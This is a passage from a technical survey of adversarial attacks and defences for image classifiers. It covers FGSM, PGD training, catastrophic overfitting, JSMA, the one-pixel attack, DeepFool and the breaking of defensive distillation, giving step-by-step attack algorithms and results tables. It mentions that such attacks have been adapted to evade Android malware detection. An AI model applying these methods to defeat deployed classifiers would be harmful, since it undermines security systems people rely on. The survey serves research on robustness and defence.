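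Sensible budgets also have an upper limit. At ε = 0.5, an attacker can turn every picture into the same uniform grey. Mądry and colleagues therefore dismiss an earlier report of 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7, since no classifier could achieve that against a competent attacker.

On CIFAR-10, Goodfellow and colleagues applied a budget of 0.1 to preprocessed images whose values had a standard deviation of roughly 0.5. The budget was therefore about a fifth of a standard deviation, and it does not convert directly into steps on the 0-to-255 scale.

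### Training on the attack

Because FGSM is so cheap, Goodfellow and colleagues could generate new adversarial examples at every training step, which had been impractical with L-BFGS. They trained a maxout network on the average of two losses, one for the ordinary picture and one for its altered copy:

½ L(θ, x, y) + ½ L(θ, x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)), y)

Adversarial training reduced the network's error on FGSM digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. It also slightly improved accuracy on ordinary digits. The original maxout network had an error of 0.94% on these, while a larger one had an error of 1.14% without adversarial training and averaged 0.782% over five runs with it.

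Training on random noise did not work as a substitute for training on adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one network on digits with ε added to or subtracted from each pixel at random, and another on digits with noise drawn evenly from −ε to ε. The networks misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of FGSM examples, about the same as a network with no protection. Random noise changes a linear score by zero on average, so it rarely gives the network a harder image to learn from.

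The adversarially trained network still misclassified some altered digits, with an average confidence of 81.4%. Its error rate was 17.9% on digits altered using its own gradient and slightly higher, 19.6%, on digits altered to fool an ordinary maxout network. An attacker who knows the network would be expected to do better than one who doesn't, and Tramèr and colleagues later cited the reversal as a hint that such training leaves a network vulnerable to transferred attacks. Goodfellow and colleagues also tested the network only against FGSM, the attack it was trained on.

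### Many small steps

A gradient describes the loss only close to the point where the attacker computes it. Suppose that brightening one pixel raises the loss at a rate of 3 for the first 0.12, and then lowers it at the same rate. With ε = 0.25, FGSM jumps past the peak. The loss rises by 0.36 and then falls by 0.39, ending 0.03 below where it began. An attacker who takes steps of 0.05 and recomputes the gradient each time moves to 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15, finds that the slope has reversed, and goes back to 0.10. The pixel then alternates between 0.10 and 0.15, where the loss is 0.30 and 0.27 above its starting value, respectively.

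Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, a paper best known for attacks that survived printing and photographing, introduced this repeated form as the basic iterative method:

xᵏ⁺¹ = Clip(xᵏ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵏ, y))), starting from x⁰ = x

1. Compute the gradient at the current picture.
2. Move every pixel value by α in the direction of its gradient's sign.
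3. Bring back any value that is now more than ε from the original, or outside the range from 0 to 255.
4. Repeat from the new picture.

With ε = 8, a value that started at 100 has to stay between 92 and 108, and one that started at 250 has to stay between 242 and 255. Kurakin and colleagues used α = 1, one unit on the 0-to-255 scale, and stopped after the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε steps. For ε = 16 this gives 20 steps.

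They also made a targeted version, which aims for the class to which the network gives the lowest probability on the original picture. The purpose was to avoid trivial successes, such as a switch from one breed of dog to another.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, compared one-step and many-step attacks on the Inception v3 classifier, using ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures. They also trained a second copy of the classifier with one-step adversarial examples making up half of each batch. All the attacks in this table aim at the least likely class. The figures are the share of pictures that the classifier still labelled correctly.

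| Training | Attack | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | One step | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| Ordinary | Repeated | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| One-step adversarial | One step | 73.5% | 74.0% | 74.5% | 73.9% |
| One-step adversarial | Repeated | 29.1% | 7.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |

Against the ordinary classifier, the one-step attack gained nothing from a budget above ε = 4, because a longer step takes the picture further from the point where the gradient was accurate. The repeated attack kept improving until the classifier mislabelled almost every picture. The choice of target also mattered, since the repeated attack without a target still left 25.9% of pictures correctly labelled at ε = 16.

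In the lower half of the table, training on one-step examples raised accuracy against one-step attacks to within a few points of the 77.6% on unaltered pictures, but it gave almost no protection against repeated steps. Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on repeated attacks and got no benefit.

Kurakin and colleagues also noticed that a network trained on FGSM examples could label the altered pictures more accurately than the originals. They called this label leaking. FGSM uses the true class to compute its perturbation and always transforms the picture in the same simple way, so the network can learn to infer the class from the perturbation. The effect disappeared when they used repeated steps, or a one-step attack that did not use the true class.

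### Random starts and the min-max problem

Mądry and colleagues thought that training on repeated attacks could work if the attack was strong enough and the network large enough. Their 2017 paper treats attack and defence as two halves of one problem:

minimise over θ the average of [ maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε ]

The inner part is the budget form of the attack, which searches for the worst perturbation of each picture. The outer part is ordinary training, except that it minimizes the loss on the worst versions of the pictures. If the maximum loss is small for a picture, no perturbation within the budget can fool the network on it. FGSM is a rough, one-step solution to the inner problem.

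For a better attempt, they used projected gradient descent (PGD), which is Kurakin and colleagues' repeated attack with a random start. The attacker first moves the picture to a random point within the budget, then follows the gradient. Whenever the picture leaves the permitted region, the attacker projects it back, which for L∞ means clipping. The attacker can repeat the attack from other random points and keep the best result.

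The loss in the inner problem has many separate peaks, so in theory an attack may stop at a low one. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of five pictures from MNIST and CIFAR-10. The runs ended at peaks that were far apart but almost equally high. They conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will not find much higher peaks than PGD does, so a network that withstands PGD should withstand other gradient attacks.

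The experiment cannot rule out a rare, much higher peak. AutoAttack did better in Reznik and colleagues' tests, which suggests that the conjecture holds only approximately.

In each training step, the program runs PGD on a batch of pictures with the current weights, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered pictures. If the loss is smooth and PGD finds the exact maximum, Danskin's theorem guarantees that this adjustment also lowers the maximum loss. Neither condition holds for a real network, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily in the experiments.

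On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues trained a network with ε = 0.3 and 40 steps of 0.01. It labelled 98.8% of unaltered digits correctly, and 89.3% under their strongest attack, which used 100 steps and 20 random starts. The accuracy of an ordinary network of the same design fell from 99.2% to 6.4% after a single FGSM step.

On CIFAR-10 they used ε = 8 on the 0-to-255 scale, with seven steps of size 2 in training and 20 steps in the hardest test. The table compares three copies of the same large network.

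| Training | Unaltered | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| On FGSM examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| On PGD examples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

A robust accuracy of 45.8% was a large improvement, though Mądry and colleagues called it "still far from satisfactory". Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by almost eight points. The network trained on FGSM examples clearly showed label leaking, scoring higher on altered pictures than on unaltered ones, and PGD defeated it completely.

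Network size also mattered. A version of the CIFAR-10 network with one-tenth the width reached 43.7% robust accuracy and only 79.4% accuracy on unaltered pictures. Very small digit networks trained against PGD gave the same answer for every digit.

The result for digits is largely due to their near-binary pixels. Mądry and colleagues found that the first layer of the robust MNIST network used only three of its 32 filters, each of which compared a pixel with a threshold, so adversarial training had produced a form of rounding. Tramèr and colleagues showed that this protection was narrow. They rotated the digits by 20 degrees before running the repeated attack, and accuracy fell to 65%, both for this network and for their own rounding classifier. Flipping five random pixels as well brought both below 50%.

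PGD training also takes much more computation than ordinary training. With seven attack steps, each update needs eight gradient calculations instead of one. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) describes the first use of PGD training on ImageNet, which ran on 53 machines with one graphics processor each.

### How a network learns to defeat a single step

A network can lower its loss on FGSM examples in two ways. It can become robust, or its loss can curve so sharply around each training image that the gradient points in a direction useless to an attacker. Tramèr and colleagues found that training on these one-step examples led to the second outcome.

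They compared the one-step perturbation with a repeated one on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. One measure was the cosine similarity of the two perturbations, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. It was 0.13 for an ordinary Inception v3 and 0.02 for the copy that Kurakin and colleagues had trained on one-step examples. The gradient was larger on average in the trained copy, but it no longer pointed toward a high loss.

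This suggested a simple way around the defence. Tramèr and colleagues used half the budget for a random step, to leave the distorted area, and the other half for a normal one-step attack. At ε = 16, the trained classifier's error rose from 26.6% to 64.8%. Two steps along the gradient raised it only to 58.3%, so near the original picture a random step helped the attacker more than a gradient step.

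Their remedy was to add adversarial examples made on other, fixed networks to the training data, since the network being trained cannot weaken an attack that doesn't use its gradient. This improved resistance to transferred examples, but repeated white-box attacks still succeeded.

The same failure, now called catastrophic overfitting, still affects one-step training, which remains attractive because it takes little compute. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, tracked the failure in a CIFAR-10 network trained with FGSM. Accuracy against ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% in a single pass through the training data, while the network remained robust to FGSM. In a second run with more frequent measurements, the similarity between the FGSM and PGD directions dropped from 0.82 to 0.00 within 100 batches.

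Researchers have found several ways to avoid the collapse. *SORA* (2026) credits Wong and colleagues with showing in 2020 that random starts can prevent it. Pan's method resets the weights to their running average when robustness suddenly drops. It reached 50.45% under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255, compared with 50.49% for a multi-step method that also averages its weights. Multi-step PGD training is still the de facto standard, according to *FastAT Benchmark* (2026).

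### How much linearity explains

The linear explanation correctly predicted that linear classifiers would be vulnerable, with the softmax classifier failing on 99.9% of altered digits, and that a single step would often fool a deep network. It also predicted that adversarial examples would fill broad regions, because any large enough step in roughly the right direction would work. When Goodfellow and colleagues moved a digit further along the FGSM direction, the logits changed nearly linearly and the wrong label persisted over a wide range. Tabacof and Valle's noise tests had also suggested that these regions were broad.

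Less linear models should behave differently. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a radial basis function (RBF) network, which responds strongly only to inputs close to a stored pattern. The network still misclassified 55.4% of the FGSM examples, but its average confidence in those errors was 1.2%, compared with 97.6% for the maxout network. This lower confidence fits the theory, although the RBF network's average confidence was only 60.6% even on unaltered test digits.

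The explanation also accounts for some of the transfer between models. If different networks learn roughly the same linear classifier, they should make the same mistakes. When a maxout network and a linear softmax classifier both misclassified an altered digit, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. For the maxout network and the RBF network, the figure was 54.3%.

The argument from the number of pixels is weaker. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, point out that the score, wᵀx, also grows with the number of pixels. A shift of 9.8 could reverse the sign of a score of 5 but not of 500. To test this, they enlarged the MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200 and trained a linear SVM on each size. Fooling the SVM on 99% of the digits took an L2 change of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones.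 Per pixel, that is about 0.16 in both cases, so having fifty times as many pixels did not make the attack less visible.

Tanay and Griffin also built a linear classifier, an SVM, that has no adversarial examples. In the images it classifies, the left half is random noise, and the right half is black for one class and white for the other. The SVM learned to ignore the noise and weight all the pixels in the right half equally. Changing its answer requires turning the right half from black to white, which also changes the true class. Linearity is therefore not sufficient to produce adversarial examples, and Tanay and Griffin attribute them to class boundaries that lie too close to the data.

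Their criticism doesn't affect the comparison with random noise. In a linear model, a chosen perturbation has about √n times the effect of a random one. But the calculation can't be used to predict whether the chosen perturbation will be small enough to escape notice, because that depends on how far the pictures lie from the boundary.

For deep networks, the success of repeated steps is evidence against a strictly linear account. If the loss were linear across the whole budget, the gradient's signs would never change, the second step would repeat the first, and FGSM would be as strong as PGD. The similarity of 0.13 that Tramèr and colleagues measured in an ordinary network is far above the near-zero value for two random directions in so many dimensions, but far below 1. Mądry and colleagues found successful perturbations that pointed partly against the gradient at the original picture. *Adversarial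 Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) notes that less linear classifiers have not turned out to be more robust.

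## Attacks that change only a few pixels

FGSM and PGD change almost every pixel by a small amount. An attacker can instead change very few pixels, each by as much as the format allows. The budget is then an L0 distance, the number of changed pixels. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) described the best-known attack of this kind, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA). This targeted white-box attack needed to change, on average, 32 of a digit's 784 pixels to make a network classify it as another digit of the attacker's choice.

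### Choosing the pixels

FGSM uses the gradient of the loss, which has one number per pixel. JSMA uses the Jacobian matrix of the class scores, which has one number for every combination of class and pixel. Each entry, ∂Zⱼ/∂xᵢ, is the rate at which the score of class j changes as pixel i gets brighter. For MNIST, the matrix has 10 × 784 = 7,840 entries.

Papernot and colleagues illustrate the use of derivatives with a tiny network that is meant to round its two inputs and compute their logical AND. For the inputs 1 and 0.37, the network outputs 0.11. For 1 and 0.43, it outputs 0.95, although the correct answer is still 0. The derivative spikes sharply between those two points and is close to zero wherever either input is near 0. An attacker can therefore use the derivatives to choose which inputs to change.

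For a digit, the attacker wants pixels that raise the score of the target class t and lower the scores of the other classes. JSMA considers pixels in pairs. For pixels p and q, the attacker computes two sums:

α = ∂Zₜ/∂xₚ + ∂Zₜ/∂x_q

β = Σⱼ≠ₜ (∂Zⱼ/∂xₚ + ∂Zⱼ/∂x_q)

If α is positive and β is negative, the pair's score is −αβ. Otherwise the attacker rejects the pair. Brightening both pixels in a high-scoring pair should raise the target's score and lower the total of the others, and at least one of these changes should be large.

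Here is one step with invented derivatives for three black pixels.

| Pixels brightened | Change in target score (α) | Change in sum of other scores (β) | −αβ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 3 | 0.5 | rejected |
| B alone | −1 | −4 | rejected |
| C alone | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| A and B | 2 | −3.5 | 7 |
| A and C | 4 | −0.5 | 2 |
| B and C | 0 | −5 | rejected |

The attacker turns A and B white. Neither pixel would have qualified alone, because A also raises the other classes' scores and B lowers the target's score, but together they raise the target's score and lower the others. Papernot and colleagues use pairs because they found that very few single pixels meet both conditions. Larger groups would offer more choice, but there are far more of them to check.

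The complete attack is a loop:

1. Compute the derivatives for the current picture.
2. Score every pair of pixels that are still available.
3. Turn the two pixels of the best pair white and remove them from the search.
4. Stop if the network now gives the picture the target label, if no pixels are left, or if the number of changed pixels has reached a limit. Otherwise start again.

The search is greedy. It takes the best pair of pixels at each step and never undoes a choice, so it can miss a smaller set that would also have worked. Papernot and colleagues set the limit at 14.5% of the pixels because a higher limit hardly raised the success rate. This allows 56 steps, or 112 pixels.

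They used the scores before softmax, as in the formulas above. With probabilities, the condition on β would be redundant, because probabilities add up to 1 and anything that raises the target's probability lowers the total of the others by the same amount. Papernot and colleagues report better results with the scores, but Wiyatno and Xu found the opposite in *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack* (2018). On one of their digit networks, the attack changed an average of 17.9 pixels with probabilities and 52.0 with scores, counting only the easiest target for each digit. A likely reason is that β gives all the other classes equal weight, so lowering the scores of eight unlikely classes can outweigh a rise in the one class whose score the target has to exceed.

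### Results on handwritten digits

Papernot and colleagues attacked a version of LeNet, an early convolutional network for reading digits. This version labelled 99.41% of the MNIST test digits correctly. They took 10,000 images from each of the training, validation and test sets and tried to make the network label every image as each of the nine other digits. They succeeded in 97.10% of the 270,000 attempts. Successful attempts changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, and each took less than a second.

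Attacks that started from a 0, 2 or 8 failed more often, while 1, 7 and 9 were easy starting points. The digits 0, 8 and 9 were easy targets, and 1 and 7 were very hard ones. Papernot and colleagues traced the network's probabilities during the attack and found that the difficult cases needed more changes to leave the original class, but about as many as usual to get from there to the target. They link this to the network's higher confidence in some digits. That may explain the hard starting points, but it doesn't obviously explain why 1 is a hard target. The attack can only add white pixels, and a 1 has fewer of them than most digits, so an attacker who starts from an 8 can't remove its loops.

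The attacker can instead darken pixels, using the same rule with the signs reversed. This succeeded in only 64.7% of 9,000 attempts. Papernot and colleagues suggest that darkening pixels leaves the network with less information that could lead it to misclassify the image. The attacker also has far fewer pixels to change, since most of an MNIST image is already black.

The first step of the attack suggests how hard the attack will be, because the attacker has few options if only a few pairs pass the two conditions. Papernot and colleagues used the share of rejected pairs as a measure called adversarial distance. On average, it roughly matched how hard it was to turn each starting digit into each target. They hoped defenders could use it to find vulnerable inputs before an attacker did.

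### Whether people could still read the digits

A person might no longer read a digit with 112 new white pixels as the same digit. When Papernot and colleagues ran the attack on an all-black image, the results for some target digits, such as 0 and 3, clearly looked like those digits.

They therefore recruited 349 people through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and showed them original and altered digits. Participants said whether each picture was a digit and, if so, which one.

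| Pictures | Seen as a digit | Read as the correct digit |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 97.4% | 95.3% |
| Up to 14.29% of pixels changed | 95% | 90% |
| More than 14.29% changed | not given | 71% |

The 14.29% threshold is 112 of the 784 pixels, the most that 56 steps can change. Nearly all the successful attacks therefore stayed within the range where people could usually read the digit. In a separate test of 5,355 pictures, the researchers varied how much they changed each chosen pixel. People read the digits about as well as the originals when pixels changed by up to 0.7, and slightly worse, at about 90%, when they changed by the full 1.

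The study supports the claim that most of the altered digits kept their true class, although people misread about five more in every hundred altered digits than originals. Papernot and colleagues also conclude that people "cannot perceive the perturbation", but they did not ask participants whether the pictures looked altered. White specks on a black background are easy to see, and *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) reproduces some JSMA pictures as examples of changes that "can be obvious to human eyes".

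A program can also detect the specks. Papernot and colleagues added up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels and found that the total was higher for altered digits than for ordinary ones in every case. They saw no reason to expect this to work on other kinds of data.

### Fewer pixels or fainter ones

Changing 32 pixels from black to white gives an L2 distance of √32, or about 5.7. The L-BFGS attack of 2013 needed an average L2 distance of only 1.6 to 1.8 on the multi-layer digit networks it was tested on, because it could spread the change over many pixels. JSMA's change is therefore small in L0, quite large in L2, and as large as possible in L∞.

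Wiyatno and Xu measured this trade-off. Their version of the attack needs no chosen target, and at each step it considers every class and both brightening and darkening. With full-size changes, it altered 14.9 inputs per digit, at an average L2 distance of 3.04. When they changed pixels in steps of 0.1, up to a maximum of 0.5 each, it altered 31.5 inputs, but the L2 distance fell to 1.71. For CIFAR-10 photographs, the same restriction raised the count only from 17.4 to 23.3 and cut the L2 distance from 2.16 to 0.54, a trade-off that an attacker who wants to avoid notice would accept.

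The pair search also takes more computation as images grow, because the attack scores every pair again at each step. A digit has 306,936 possible pairs of pixels. If each colour value counts separately, a CIFAR-10 photograph has about 4.7 million pairs and an ImageNet input about 11.3 billion. Papernot and colleagues wrote that they had no reason to think the method would do worse on larger networks, but they tried it only on digits, where building the saliency map was already the slowest part. Carlini and Wagner later designed an L0 attack that chooses pixels differently.

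JSMA is better suited than FGSM to inputs that an attacker can only switch on or off. Suppose an input records whether a program requests camera access, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. If FGSM raises this input to 0.25, the result doesn't correspond to any possible program. JSMA changes only a few inputs and moves each one all the way from 0 to 1. The version that brightens pixels never removes a feature that is already present. Papernot and colleagues expected the small number of changes to help with malware, which is harder to alter than a picture, and other researchers soon adapted the attack to Android apps.

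### The one-pixel attack

Su and colleagues set the L0 budget to its minimum of one pixel, which the attack could change to any colour. The attack is black-box and needs only the probabilities the network returns.

The attacker has to find five numbers for each pixel: its column, its row, and its red, green and blue values. Su and colleagues searched for them using differential evolution, which improves a whole population of guesses at once.

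1. Start with 400 random candidates, each a list of five numbers.
2. Make a new candidate, or child, for each existing one. Pick three candidates at random and add half the difference between two of them to the third.
3. Try the child and its parent on the picture, and keep whichever gives the target class the higher probability.
4. Repeat for up to 100 generations, stopping early if the target's probability passes 50%.

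If the three candidates picked at random lie in columns 10, 20 and 14, for instance, the child's column is 10 + 0.5 × (20 − 14) = 13. The other four numbers follow the same rule. The differences are large while the candidates are scattered, so the search covers the whole picture, and they shrink as the candidates gather around promising pixels. Each child competes only with its own parent, which prevents a single good candidate from displacing the others too early.

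The reported success rate depends heavily on which pictures the researchers counted. Su and colleagues first used a CIFAR-10 test set from Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions, in which many pictures are rotated, blurred or noisy. They drew 500 pictures for each of three networks, including some that the network already got wrong. They then repeated the test on the original CIFAR-10 test set, using only pictures the network had labelled correctly. The table gives the share of pictures for which the attack produced any wrong label.

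| Network | Kaggle set, evolved pixel | Kaggle set, random pixel | Original set, evolved pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-convolutional network | 68.71% | 49.70% | 22.60% |
| Network in Network | 72.85% | 41.72% | 35.20% |
| VGG16 | 63.53% | 15.57% | 31.40% |

The original set gives the fairer measure because images the classifier already got wrong don't count as successful attacks. On that set, changing one pixel was enough to cause a mistake in roughly a quarter to a third of the images. Attacks aimed at one chosen class succeeded only 3.56% to 6.00% of the time. The paper's claim that one pixel is enough for "most of the natural images" holds only for the Kaggle set.

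The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) gives a higher success rate, 70.97%, and a higher average confidence, 97.47%, both from an earlier version of the paper. *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019), which used the same search settings, counted only attacks on images that the network classified correctly before the attack.

The random-pixel column shows that weak spots were common in two of the networks, where changing pixels at random changed the label of over 40% of the Kaggle pictures. It is harder to tell how much the evolutionary search added, because the paper says both that the random search made 100 tries per picture and that it used the same number of evaluations as the evolutionary search, 80,000.

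Su and colleagues changed one pixel in each of 150 ImageNet photographs and fooled AlexNet on 16.04% of them. One pixel was 1 in 51,529 of each photograph, compared with 1 in 1,024 of the smaller images they attacked. They kept the search the same size even though there were 50 times as many positions to try, so a longer search might have succeeded more often. AlexNet's average confidence in its wrong answers was only 22.91%.

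The one-pixel attack is slow, needing an average of 12,400 to 20,000 evaluations for a CIFAR-10 picture and 25,600 for an ImageNet one. It also changes the pixel a lot, moving its colour values by an average of 123 to 158 steps on the 0-to-255 scale, about half the full range. A viewer can often see the dot in a picture 32 pixels wide, but it hardly affects what the picture shows, so the true class almost certainly stays the same.

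Su and colleagues argue that their result weakens the explanation Goodfellow and colleagues gave for FGSM, in which many small changes add up. In the linear digit model from the previous section, with weights of size 0.05, turning one black pixel white would move the score by only 0.05, compared with 9.8 for FGSM. If one pixel changes a network's answer, the network must respond to that pixel much more steeply, or the picture must already lie close to the boundary between two classes. The results suggest that closeness to the boundary matters. The attack turned cats into dogs far more easily than into cars, and it succeeded less often on the cleaner pictures, which the networks labelled with more confidence. Because the attack failed on most of those cleaner pictures, it shows a different kind of weakness but doesn't refute the linear account. *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* also notes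 that a network open to the usual attacks may resist this one, and vice versa.

### Single-pixel attacks since 2017

The one-pixel attack started a small line of research. *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (Morshed, Islam and colleagues, 2026) covers 32 studies published up to February 2026. Differential evolution is still the most common search method, but others need far less computation. For example, RISOPA combines evolutionary search with gradient information and reportedly runs up to 57 times faster, though it requires partial access to the model. Researchers have also extended the attack from small photographs to medical scans, faces and traffic signs.

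Morshed and colleagues conclude that the practical threat is limited. Almost all the experiments let the attacker set a pixel to an exact value and feed the picture straight into the network. With a camera, noise, blur or changes in lighting can spoil a one-pixel change, and ordinary compression, resizing or noise removal can often undo it. They consider the attack more useful for finding weak spots in a model. They are less cautious in their abstract, where they write that a single pixel can "reliably induce high-confidence misclassification". The original CIFAR-10 results do not support that claim.

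Success rates are also hard to compare, because the studies use different pictures, networks and rules for counting a success. Most use datasets of small pictures, such as MNIST and CIFAR-10, where each pixel makes up a larger part of the picture. Almost all the evidence comes from convolutional networks, but many newer classifiers are vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches and process the patches together. A patch might dilute the effect of one altered pixel, but none of the 32 studies measured this.

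## Finding the smallest change

An attack that changes a picture more than necessary makes the classifier look more robust than it is. FGSM changes too much because it takes one step of fixed size, and JSMA does so because it never undoes a change to a pixel. The L-BFGS attack of 2013 searched for the smallest change but was slow. In 2015 and 2016 researchers developed better ways to find it, and one of the new attacks broke the most promising defence of the time.

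### DeepFool

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, started from a case with an exact answer. Suppose a linear classifier chooses between two classes by the sign of a score, f(x) = wᵀx + b. The boundary between the classes lies where the score is zero. The shortest way there runs at right angles to the boundary, along the direction of w, and its length is |f(x)|/‖w‖. The smallest perturbation in L2 distance is therefore

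δ = −f(x) · w / ‖w‖²

Suppose the input has two numbers, with w = (3, 4) and f(x) = 10. The length of w is √(9 + 16) = 5, so the boundary is 10/5 = 2 away. The formula gives δ = −10 × (3, 4)/25 = (−1.2, −1.6), which has length 2. Adding δ to x lowers the score by 3 × 1.2 + 4 × 1.6 = 10, to zero.

A network's score is curved, so DeepFool treats it as linear around the current picture, with the gradient in place of w. It steps to the point where this approximation reaches zero, computes a new gradient there, and repeats. With a single input, this is Newton's method for finding where a function equals zero. For example, f(x) = x² − 1 has a boundary at x = 1. At a starting point of x = 2, the score is 3 and the slope is 4, so the first step has length 3/4 and ends at 1.25. The next two steps reach 1.025 and 1.0003.

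In this example, the steps get closer to the boundary but never cross it, so DeepFool multiplies the total perturbation by 1.02. This moves the input to about 0.98, just across the boundary.

With many classes, there is a boundary between the current class and each of the others. DeepFool works out which one is nearest:

1. For each other class, compute how far its score is below that of the original class, and the gradient of this gap.
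2. Divide the gap by the length of its gradient to estimate the distance to that boundary.
3. Step to the nearest estimated boundary, using the formula above.
4. Stop if the label has changed. Otherwise repeat from the new picture.

The class with the second-highest score isn't always the nearest. If class A trails the predicted class by 4 and the gradient of that gap has length 2, the boundary with A is 2 away. If class B trails by 6 but the gradient of its gap has length 6, the boundary with B is 1 away, so DeepFool moves towards B.

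Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues note that the method is greedy and may miss the smallest perturbation, but in their tests it usually fooled the network in fewer than three steps. They measured each perturbation's L2 length as a share of the image's L2 length.

| Network | Pictures | DeepFool | FGSM | L-BFGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | 0.20 | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| Fully connected | MNIST | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.12 |
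| LeNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.030 | 0.13 | 0.039 |
| Network in Network | CIFAR-10 | 0.023 | 0.12 | 0.024 |
| CaffeNet | ImageNet | 0.0027 | 0.035 | not tested |
| GoogLeNet | ImageNet | 0.0019 | 0.047 | not tested |

DeepFool found slightly smaller perturbations than L-BFGS did, and found them much faster. On a laptop, DeepFool took 1.1 seconds to perturb one CIFAR-10 picture for the Network in Network classifier, while L-BFGS took more than 50 seconds. For the two ImageNet networks, a change about 1/400 or 1/500 the length of the picture, with both treated as vectors of pixel values, was enough to change the label.

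The comparison with FGSM is less fair. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used one FGSM perturbation size for each dataset and network, large enough to fool the network on 90% of the pictures, so FGSM changed the easier pictures much more than necessary. FGSM also changes all pixels by the same amount, which suits L∞ rather than L2. When the researchers adapted DeepFool to L∞, its perturbations on digits and CIFAR-10 photographs were about two to three times smaller than FGSM's, compared with three to five times smaller in L2.

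Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also showed that an imprecise attack can mislead a defender. They trained the Network in Network classifier further on FGSM examples and measured its robustness with both FGSM and DeepFool after each pass through the data. The FGSM measurements overstated the benefit of this training and missed a loss of robustness after the first pass that DeepFool detected.

### Training at a high temperature

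In the same month, November 2015, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues published a defence that seemed to stop their own attack, JSMA, almost completely. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* adapted distillation, a technique for compressing networks in which a small network learns to copy the probabilities that a large one gives to each class. Defensive distillation uses two networks of the same size.

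The method relies on a softmax with an extra constant T, called the temperature:

F(x)ᵢ = exp(Z(x)ᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(Z(x)ⱼ/T)

With T = 1 this is the usual softmax. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more equal. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at T = 1, but 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30 at T = 10. Training has four steps:

1. Train a network on the ordinary labels at a high temperature, such as T = 100.
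2. Run it on the training pictures and record the probabilities. These are called soft labels. A badly written 7 might get 0.6 for 7 and 0.4 for 1.
3. Train a second network of the same design on the soft labels, at the same temperature.
4. Set T back to 1 and use the second network as the classifier.

Papernot and colleagues expected soft labels to discourage overconfident answers and so make the network respond more smoothly to small changes. They tested this with JSMA on 100 pictures from each dataset, targeting all nine wrong classes for each picture and changing at most 112 features.

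| Training | Attack success, MNIST | Attack success, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| Distilled, T = 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| Distilled, T = 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| Distilled, T = 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

The defence lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by no more than 1.37 percentage points at any temperature. A follow-up, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016), reported that it also cut the success rate of FGSM on digits from 88.03% to less than 1.5%, with ε = 0.3.

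The original paper argued that defensive distillation would not start an arms race, because existing attacks were "designed to be approximately optimal regardless of the targeted model". But JSMA is a greedy search and FGSM takes a single step, so neither is guaranteed to be approximately optimal.

### How the gradients disappeared

Papernot and colleagues found that distillation shrank the gradients attackers use by factors of more than 10³⁰. At a distillation temperature of T = 100, the mean gradient was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with eight for the ordinary network. They took this as evidence of a smoother classifier.

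Carlini and Wagner gave a different explanation. During training, the softmax divides every logit by T, so the network learns to produce logits about T times as large. When the defender sets T back to 1, the logits stay large. On digits, the average sum of the logits' absolute values was 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for one distilled at T = 100.

Suppose the logits 2, 1 and 0 become 200, 100 and 0. At T = 1, the probabilities are then 1, about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ and about 10⁻⁸⁷. If the first class is correct, the gradient of the loss at the original logits was −0.33, 0.24 and 0.09. At the larger logits, all three numbers are zero or so close to it that 32-bit arithmetic can barely represent them. Backpropagation multiplies these numbers to get the gradient at each pixel, so that gradient vanishes too, and FGSM, which uses only its sign, leaves the image unchanged.

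Multiplying all the logits by 100 removes the gradient that attackers followed to find adversarial examples. It doesn't change which logit is largest, so every label and class boundary stays the same and the adversarial examples still exist.

L-BFGS, DeepFool and the version of JSMA used in the distillation paper all failed because they relied on gradients of the probabilities. The original JSMA uses the logits, which don't flatten out, yet it also failed. Carlini and Wagner say this is because it gives very unlikely classes as much weight as likely ones, and that larger logits make the problem worse. That can't be the whole explanation, because multiplying every logit by the same number would leave JSMA's choice of pixels unchanged.

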